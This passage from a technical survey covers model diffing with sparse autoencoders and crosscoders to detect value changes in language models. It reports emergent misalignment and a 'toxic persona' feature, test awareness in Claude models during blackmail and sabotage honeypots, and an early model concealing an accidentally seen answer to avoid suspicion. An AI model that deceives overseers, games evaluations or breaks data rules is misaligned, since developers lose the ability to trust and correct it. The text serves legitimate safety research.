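OpenAI's search of a base-model SAE is the clearest case. To explain emergent misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of these datasets produced broad misalignment, but the matching datasets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

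Misalignment also emerged in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already represented. They trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using pre-training text, because they expected the important concepts to form during pre-training.

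The SAE has 2.1 million features and uses the middle layer. The researchers applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the extra fine-tuning, so they were comparing two chat models. For each feature $j$ they computed

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,after} - \bar z_j^{\,before}$$

where the bar is an average over the tokens of the test conversations, leaving out the system message (the standing instructions at the start). The conversations came from 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers averaged $\Delta_j$ over nine misaligned models and ranked the features by the result.

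They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. They kept the ones that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the strength for each, allowing at most 10% of the answers to become incoherent, which left ten features. Subtracting these from the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

The ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase. The one with the strongest effect was 10th, so nine features rose more but had weaker effects. Averaging over tokens favours features that rise slightly on every token. If a formatting feature rises by 0.2 on every token, its $\Delta_j$ is 0.2. A feature that rises by 10 on one token in a hundred has a $\Delta_j$ of 0.1 and ranks lower, though it may have far more influence on the answer. Someone who read only the first 100 features and did no steering would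 have seen four of the ten, among 96 others.

Wang and colleagues call the 10th-ranked feature the "toxic persona". In web text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

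They argue that pre-training teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because that character makes the wrong answers more likely, and this also brings out the character's other habits. The reasoning models' written thoughts support this explanation, since the models sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" after training on wrong answers. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour, which also suggests that the earlier training changed which character was active rather than erasing what the model had learned about good behaviour.

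The toxic persona feature describes only part of the change. Steering with it made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. Obviously wrong training data tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong data tended to activate a feature for understatement.

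### Using the persona feature as an early warning

In the main experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The researchers had selected the feature partly using those same models, so two other results are better evidence that it can warn of misalignment.

The toxic persona feature was more active in two cases where a model scored zero for misalignment. In the first, Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct training data. The model became measurably misaligned once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The second case was a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it, and the model was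 more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

The toxic persona feature can also miss misalignment. Its activation barely rose in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though they gave misaligned answers, many of them half garbled. Wang and colleagues think these answers have a different cause. A low reading therefore rules out only one cause of bad behaviour.

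Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour they could already measure. To see how much their results depended on this, they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could feasibly read descriptions of 100 features, and so might have noticed them. But the steering step needs a behaviour to score, and the researchers do not know how an auditor without one would decide which of the 100 matter. They also describe their own case as relatively easy, because the fine-tuning run was brief and the behaviour appears without much sampling. They suggest that crosscoders may be necessary for longer and broader training.

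Later work has kept the ranking but changed how features are chosen from it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) measures the shift in a way that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on bad medical advice isn't flagged for talking about medicine. The researchers take the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area, then choose among these by hand. They give priority to descriptions that mention jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery, and to suppressed features for refusal or empathy. This is a sensible way to find more features like the known ones, but it would be a poor way to find an unfamiliar kind of misalignment, because it favours descriptions that researchers already associate with the problem.

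### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic made the same kind of comparison on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The concern was that a model might behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked more often that it was being tested as training went on. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model's internal representations had changed in the same way, and whether the change affected its behaviour.

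The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pre-training). They checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots about as well. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model on eight sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation changed. Some of the prompts were honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In one set, the model can blackmail someone with information it read in company emails.

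Four features related to fake or artificial text were among the ten that rose most on at least one of these tests. The table gives their ranks, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
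| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The synthetic honeypot column is the most informative because the researchers measured activations there only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's own comments about being in a test. On the other three sets they included the model's responses, and the features may have been firing on such comments.

The researchers knew that the model had mentioned tests when they picked out the four features by hand and wrote their labels. An automated process labelled most of the other features. Much of the rest of the ranking consisted of entries such as colons after field names in structured data, word fragments and programming syntax, so someone without that knowledge might have passed over "machine-generated text" as one more formatting feature. Anthropic also notes that the synthetic honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in the model's training,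 so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with that style of text.

On the honeypots, the features that fell most included those for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers took this as a hint that the model had become more aligned. On a set of questions about the model's opinions, the feature that fell most represented an AI reflecting on itself. It is less clear whether that change is an improvement or a loss.

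### Suppressing the test-awareness features

To find out whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted each feature's direction at every token. They did the same with six more SAE features and four contrastive vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between a model's activations on two opposed prompts, in this case pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

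All of the vectors made the model remark less often on being tested. Their effect on its actions varied widely between tests. The table gives the rates of misaligned actions before and after steering, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Test | Model remarks on the test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, most effective vectors | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
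| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the honeypots, most of the vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%. The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length, and none caused any misaligned actions. So the 8–9% rate is unlikely to come from just any disturbance of that size.

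If the results from the most effective vectors are taken at face value, recognising the test could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but only a small part on research sabotage. The honeypot estimate is probably too high. The researchers tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the text coherent, and the 8–9% figure comes from the best of 14 vectors. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing out any of its usual deliberation. But subtracting a few directions may not remove all of the model's awareness of the test, which would make the measured effect too small.

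The researchers considered another explanation, that the vectors mix test awareness with something like ethical concern. Subtracting such a vector would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. They think this unlikely, because neither the contrastive prompts nor the texts that activate the features mention good or bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out. They also point out that recognising a test need not involve deception, since it might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

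In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had some of the strongest effects. In one conversation, the model used personal data marked "do not use" to train a classifier, and wrote that it knew this broke the policy. The increase in harmful behavior came mainly from the model going along with harmful instructions, and the researchers did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own.

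They also checked whether the features matter without steering. They had the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved often enough to measure, answer each of the 100 honeypot prompts ten times. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Test awareness therefore seems to play a part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but it explains little of the variation between responses.

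The same investigation used the models' outputs as well. The researchers generated text from the amplified scores

$$\ell^{final} + \alpha\,(\ell^{final} - \ell^{earlier})$$

where $\alpha = 1$ doubles the difference between the final model and an earlier one. The amplified model remarked on tests more often and earlier in its responses. It was also blunter, and sometimes answered factual mistakes with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against sycophancy, and takes it as a sign that such training could go too far.

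### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from training, along with other parts that it suspected of encouraging test awareness. An early snapshot mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the rate was similar to Sonnet 4.5's. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a second comparison of post-training snapshots, in which researchers read the ten features that rose most on each test.

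This time the results were harder to interpret. A feature for narrative storytelling was among the top ten on all three honeypot tests and ranked second on two of them. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as fiction or role-play, but Anthropic calls the significance of the trend unclear. On the blackmail test, a feature for refusing harmful instructions was among those that fell most, but features for harmful content fell too, so the model may simply have represented the whole scenario as less threatening.

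On a test in which a developer instructs the model to mislead a user, features for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) ranked second and third among those that rose. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to decline such requests by treating them like attacks. The diff provides a hypothesis about why the model behaves well, which testing its answers alone would not, but the card describes no steering with these features to confirm it.

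Suppressing test awareness had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour in the simulated conversations rose modestly, and steering with random features produced similar but smaller increases. Misaligned actions were as common as before on two of the honeypot tests and slightly more common on the blackmail test. The vectors and the tests differed between the two models, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic concludes that test awareness influences Opus 4.5 less.

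The researchers also tracked a preselected list of features through part of the reinforcement learning. Those for deception and test awareness did not rise substantially. One that makes the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely did rise early in post-training, and it fired on formatting marks as well as on parts of the sentence "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." Judging by these passages, the feature seems closer to a marker of the model's identity as an assistant than to a sign of changed allegiance, as a label like "loyalty" would imply.

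Model diffing was still routine in 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 devotes a section of its alignment assessment to it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again measured the effect of test awareness, but with contrastive vectors instead of dictionary features. Suppressing test awareness in an early version moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

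The same card also describes using dictionary features on a single model, without comparing versions. An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. It ran too broad a search and saw the answer by accident, then submitted it with a widened confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating fired once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired while it chose the interval. Anthropic saw no such cover-ups in the final version. Reading one model this way can help distinguish an accident from concealment, but it can't show when in training the tendency to conceal arose.

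According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this test awareness has had modest effects on its behaviour.

### Following a feature through many checkpoints

The system-card comparisons mostly look at two points in training. A crosscoder can cover many points at once if each snapshot takes the place of a model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pre-training. Each snapshot has its own decoder vector for each feature, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training. Ge and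 colleagues checked this interpretation separately with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at various later points. Most of these lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Around step 1,000, most features also turned to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. The crosscoder kept track of them through this change, but a researcher who followed a fixed direction from the start would have lost them.

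Simpler features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding word appeared at roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features that continue a repeated pattern mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But across 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between a feature's complexity and when it peaked was only 0.31. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance on grammatical tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, so the method can connect the growth of particular features to the growth of a skill.

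None of these features concerns values, and Pythia is not a chat model. But the same design could, in principle, show when during post-training a feature such as the toxic persona begins to grow. Developers could then look at what the model was learning at that time.

One difficulty is that decoder lengths can make a feature's growth look more sudden than it is. If a feature's true lengths in four successive snapshots are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the sparsity penalty shortens each by 0.25, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the learned lengths will be 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.55. The feature will seem to first appear in the third snapshot, although it was present in the first. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that is closer to a count of active features than the plain L1 penalty is, which should lessen this effect.

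The other difficulty is that fine-tuning seems to change how often existing persona features fire, and a crosscoder would have to represent this reuse with separate features. Running one fixed SAE on every snapshot avoids this problem, as long as the SAE still reconstructs the activations well. A crosscoder also needs more computation as the number of snapshots grows.

### Searching without a known behaviour

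Wang and colleagues describe audits for unknown problems as the harder case and cite an experiment by Marks and others (2025), who trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then gave the model to four teams without telling them this. Three teams worked out the hidden objective. They used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The experiment shows that a blind audit can succeed and can make use of dictionary features. It is weaker evidence for dictionaries in particular, since the teams had several tools, and an outside auditor would rarely have the training data.

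The experiment influenced *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, which set out to build a toolkit for testing diffing methods on models with known changes. These tests start from a planted behaviour, but an auditor with no particular suspicion would have to choose among the thousands of features that Anthropic cautions a single diff can produce.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* opens with this case, asks whether model diffing could have caught the problem, and answers "maybe". The post's experiments don't involve sycophancy, so this remains a suggestion. A direct test would need activations from GPT-4o before and after the update, which outside researchers don't have.

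The nearest evidence comes from the Claude system cards. On prompts about sycophancy, features for factual explanation rose during the training of Sonnet 4.5, and a feature for hedged answers rose in Opus 4.5. The Sonnet 4.5 change matched a fall in sycophancy that Anthropic had already measured from the model's answers. A diff can therefore detect this kind of change, at least on prompts chosen to bring it out. But a developer who has such prompts can also read the answers, and the flattery in the GPT-4o update was not subtle. The diff would have been more useful if it had flagged the change on ordinary conversations, or in an early snapshot before the answers changed. The rise of the toxic persona feature at 5% bad data suggests that an early signal is possible, though for a different behaviour and with a feature that the researchers had already identified.

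## Deciding what a diff says about a model's values

A model's values change when it starts to favour something different across many situations. "Favour" here describes a pattern in the model's answers, whether or not the model wants anything. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model tax law and makes its answers shorter. These are changes of topic and style. If the model also starts recommending the cheapest option, whether the question is about tax, a leaking roof or caring for an elderly parent, its values have changed too. A diff could contain a feature for each of these three changes, and the features would look much the same in a list.

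### Measuring what a model favours

Researchers can measure such a pattern without looking inside the model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic as its average stance over many questions about that topic:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,p(\text{support}),\; p(\text{neutral}),\; p(\text{oppose})\,\big]$$

Here $x$ runs over the questions on topic $T$, $y$ runs over the model's answers, and each $p$ is the probability that an answer takes the corresponding stance. They used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o judge the stances. The drift between two checkpoints is the difference between their values of $v(T)$.

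When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When they used synthetic instructions instead, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The chatbot conversations came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the model may have learned a way of answering rather than a view. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model also becomes more even-handed in other tasks, such as choosing which sources to cite in a summary.

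An average can also hide how widely a behaviour is spread. Wang and colleagues measured a misalignment score of 7% for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, before they fine-tuned it on bad advice. The score came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. On their 44 prompts, a model would score about 7% if it always answered three prompts badly and the rest well, or if it answered every prompt badly 7% of the time. Only the second model has anything like a general disposition to answer badly, although the first may be just as dangerous to some users.

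A disposition should also extend to questions not covered in training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training answers that matched one group from 0% to 100%, then tested the models on held-out questions. The preference carried over, but it was weaker and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. The models exaggerated the mix in the training data when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned first. A model can therefore show a stronger or weaker preference depending on whether it reasons before answering.

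### From a feature to a disposition

A researcher who claims that a diff shows a change in a model's values needs separate evidence that a feature differs between the models, that the feature affects behaviour, and that the behaviour is general.

There is evidence that a feature differs between the models when it scores low on both latent scaling ratios and has a match in more than one training run, since runs vary. This evidence supports only the claim that, on certain tokens, the fine-tuned model's activations contain a direction that the base model's lack.

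The evidence for an effect on behaviour is steering in both directions, with random features as a control. A large difference in activation is no substitute, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found when they ranked features by estimated effect instead. For feature $i$ at token $t$, they computed

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

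where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer. The result estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature's component returned to its average. If the gradient along the direction is −0.5 and the component is 3 above average, $\delta$ is 1.5. If the component is 10 above average but the gradient is zero, $\delta$ is 0, although the feature would rank high in a list of activation differences.

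They tested this on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of its answers, each with one bad and one good answer to the same prompt. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broad fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. But attribution requires examples of the behaviour, so researchers can't use it to find a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

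The same feature ranked first in a second test, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature fires on heated political writing, and the researchers call it "provocative". Of their candidates, it was the strongest for steering a model towards both misalignment and undue validation. Few people would have guessed the second effect from the label alone.

Evidence of a general disposition has to come from the model's unsteered behaviour. Anthropic reports that suppressing the Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism had no notable effect, so the feature shows what Llama can produce when steered, not what it favours. Suppressing Qwen's party-alignment feature did change the model's answers, so that feature contributes to its ordinary behaviour. But steering with it on prompts about other countries made the model write about the Chinese Communist Party,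 so the feature is specific to the Party rather than a general tendency towards propaganda.

How easily a model's preference gives way under pressure also matters, and a questionnaire score doesn't measure it. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended up preferring Republican answers, some of which had done so since the first stage of training and others of which had been neutral at that stage. Among models with two training stages, an intervention called Override, applied while the model runs, flipped about 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. Some of this gap may come from differences in how strong the preference was, since both groups include any model with an agreement score below 0.4.

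### Representations and concepts

An exclusive feature is a claim about how one model represents a concept, not about whether the other model has that concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes this distinction for its own results. The party-alignment feature means that Qwen has a direction for this concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations, though Llama may still have the concept.

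This distinction matters for values because a model can represent a value without acting on it. A model that writes convincing villains must have some representation of malice. To judge its values, we need to know whether that representation influences the answers it gives as an assistant. A feature can also be exclusive to one model without any difference in behaviour. For example, an earlier model might represent "the user is mistaken" through two features that fire together, one for the user's claim and one for a contradiction. If fine-tuning merges them into one direction, a dictionary may list a new feature even though both models recognise mistakes equally well. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call it an open question whether the features they extract reflect real differences in how models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

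### Old concepts in new situations

A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat-tuning from an existing one that now fires in different situations, which Minder and colleagues consider a significant limitation. This makes some entries ambiguous in a list of what a model has learned, and it may obscure the most important case when the aim is to detect a change in values.

A base model trained on novels and letters probably represents the wish for someone's approval, because many characters have it. Suppose that after fine-tuning, this concept becomes active whenever the model is deciding whether to point out a user's mistake, and the model then doesn't mention it. The model's values have changed in a way that affects almost every conversation, but it has no new concept. A crosscoder might represent the concept with a fine-tuned-only feature, which would make it look new, or with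 one of tens of thousands of shared features that nobody inspects.

Two tests on the earlier model help separate the possibilities. One is to check whether its activations contain the feature's direction on any ordinary text. The other is to steer it with that direction and see whether the behaviour appears.

| Direction appears in the earlier model's activations | Steering the earlier model produces the behaviour | Most likely explanation |
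|---|---|---|
| no | no | a new concept, or an old one along another direction |
| yes | yes | an old concept that now fires in new situations |
| yes | no | an old concept that later layers now use differently |
| no | yes | later layers could already respond to a signal that earlier layers did not produce |

The toxic persona feature fits the second row, because it already fired on ordinary web text and steering with it misaligned the original GPT-4o.

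Kassem and colleagues steered original models with the misalignment direction and concluded that it corresponds to a normally inactive capability those models already have. Steering alone doesn't establish this, because the researcher supplies the signal. The original model may never produce that direction on its own, in which case the feature belongs in the last row.

The third row also has a real example, from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). Ward, Lin and colleagues studied why a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stops and reconsiders, while the Llama model it came from doesn't. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and averaged the activations at layer 10 over the tokens shortly before the reasoning model changed course. Subtracting the overall average gave them one steering vector for each model, and the two vectors had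 a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as often as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents whatever the vector stands for, but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. The direction is active in many contexts where no backtracking follows, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof.

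A crosscoder on layer 10 might well have listed this direction as shared, since both models have it there. If a model's values changed in the same way, the relevant feature would be in both models, but later layers would respond to it differently. A search for changed values should therefore include shared features. For each candidate, a researcher can compare how often it fires in the two models on the same prompts and how strongly steering with it affects each model.

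### Confirming a lead

These objections apply to inferring a model's values directly from a list of features, but the list can still help decide what to test. For example, anyone can follow up on the copyright feature in GPT-OSS by asking both models for song lyrics and counting the refusals. A conclusion based on those counts holds whether or not the feature is exclusive to one model or the concept is new.

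This is a good reply as long as someone can think of the right situations to test and the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. They deliberately exclude milder answers, such as expressing a desire for more power. If fine-tuning had given a model only that desire, the model would have scored zero on their test, and a feature that correctly indicated the change would have looked like a false positive. A model that recognises tests may also answer differently in them than it would in use.

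A feature may matter even if steering fails to confirm its effect. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, features for Falun Gong and for conflicts involving Native Americans were interpretable, but steering with them had no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that these features are finer-grained or merely correlated parts of broader features that do affect behaviour. Steering can also fail because many features carry the same signal, as with the sleeper agent whose backdoor survived the removal of any single feature.

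### What an empty diff can miss

A diff is empty when no feature passes the checks. Fine-tuning may have changed nothing important, or the method may have missed the change.

The change may lie in a part of the model that the dictionary doesn't cover. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added vectors to a base model's residual stream and trained them with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The vector at the last layer mostly affects the first token of the answer, raising the probability of words such as "To" and "Step". The vector one layer earlier works mainly through the last MLP and the conversion to token scores. Together with the vectors at other layers, they account for much of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

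A vector added at the last layer doesn't change the activations at any earlier layer on the same text. A crosscoder trained on the middle layer would therefore get the same activations from both models and show no difference, even though the models begin their answers differently. Training dictionaries on late layers as well would help, but each one takes more compute. Even a dictionary on every layer describes activations, not the weights that respond to them, so a change like the one Ward and colleagues found could show up only through its effects on later activations.

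Some changes reach the layer the dictionary covers but are too small for it to learn, especially after narrow fine-tuning. Others end up in the reconstruction error, which for Gemma 2 2B still contained much of the chat model's behaviour.

The training text may also lack whatever triggers the new behaviour. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses crosscoders to look for side effects of fine-tuning and of unlearning (training a model to forget something). It reports that general text works well for this because it covers many subjects, including harmful ones. But such text is less useful for rare capabilities, which may need extra examples.

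Whether a trigger phrase is too rare for a crosscoder to learn a feature for it depends on the size of the training set. If the phrase occurs on average once in a billion tokens and the crosscoder trains on 100 million, the expected number of occurrences is 0.1, and the chance that it never appears is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about ten times, which is probably still too few.

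The value of an empty diff as reassurance depends on how likely the method was to find a real change. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has shifted the model's values, and that the method would detect such a shift 60% of the time and would never flag anything otherwise. After an empty diff, the probability of a shift is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 0.04$$

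If the method detects only 20% of such shifts, the probability is about 8%, hardly lower than before. The published tests cover planted and mostly narrow behaviours, so the detection rate for a broad shift in values is unknown. A developer could estimate it by fine-tuning a copy of the model towards a mild version of the feared shift, on data as varied as the real update's, and running the same comparison on the copy.

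### Change, level and the reference version

A diff measures how much a model differs from another version, but not what values either version has. The argument below about which version to compare with is based on this limitation, not on experiments.

The survey experiments illustrate how a model can have a strong preference that further training barely changes. Liu and colleagues started with models whose agreement with Democratic answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained these further with direct preference optimisation, which makes a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one. When the training answers were evenly balanced between the two parties, the models stayed close to their initial preferences. Comparing a strongly partisan model before and after this stage would have shown little change in its preference, even though the model would still have sided with the same party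 on most questions.

Anthropic recommends comparing base and fine-tuned models when the new model is a modified version of "a trusted previous one". The previous version doesn't meet that condition if nobody has checked it for the behaviour in question.

A similar problem arises when a smaller "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs. Liu and colleagues found that students took on their teachers' value preferences even when the training examples contained no explicit opinion questions. A diff between student and teacher would probably place the inherited preference among the shared features, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it either.

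Small changes between successive versions can also add up. Suppose that a verified version agrees with a user's false claim 2% of the time and that each update raises the rate by one percentage point. If the method can detect only changes of three points or more, every comparison between neighbouring versions will be empty. After ten updates the rate will be 12%. The drift measure used by Bhatia and colleagues adds up in the same way, because it is a difference between checkpoints:

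$$v_{10}(T) - v_0(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(v_k(T) - v_{k-1}(T)\big)$$

Developers should compare each new version with the last one they tested directly for the behaviour in question and found acceptable. For a chat model, this should normally be an earlier chat version, not the base model. The base model has no settled behaviour as an assistant to test, and a diff against it would mix the features that create the assistant with any that change what the assistant favours.

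An older reference will usually differ from the model in more ways, so the diff will contain more features and the relevant ones will be harder to find. If the developer has since changed the architecture, the comparison will need a method such as the dedicated feature crosscoder, which produces many false positives. A reference can also lose its verified status, for example if later evidence shows that it recognised the tests it passed as tests. Comparing the model with its immediate predecessor is still useful for finding out when a change occurred.

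In the table below, a feature is confirmed if it passes the specificity checks, steers behaviour more than random features do, and matches a difference in how the two models answer without steering.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed feature | Fine-tuning changed this behaviour, and the feature contributes to it | Whether the behaviour is general, and whether the concept is new or reused | Test unsteered answers on unrelated topics and under pressure; look for the direction in the earlier model and steer that model too |
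| Unconfirmed feature | The models' activations differ along this direction on certain text | Whether the difference affects behaviour at all | Repeat the training run; steer at several strengths and with groups of related features; write new prompts based on the feature's passages |
| Empty diff | The method found no change in the layer and text it covered | Changes elsewhere or too small to detect, and every problem that the reference version already had | Test the method on a planted change; add other layers and rarer text; compare with the last verified version; test the new model's behaviour directly |
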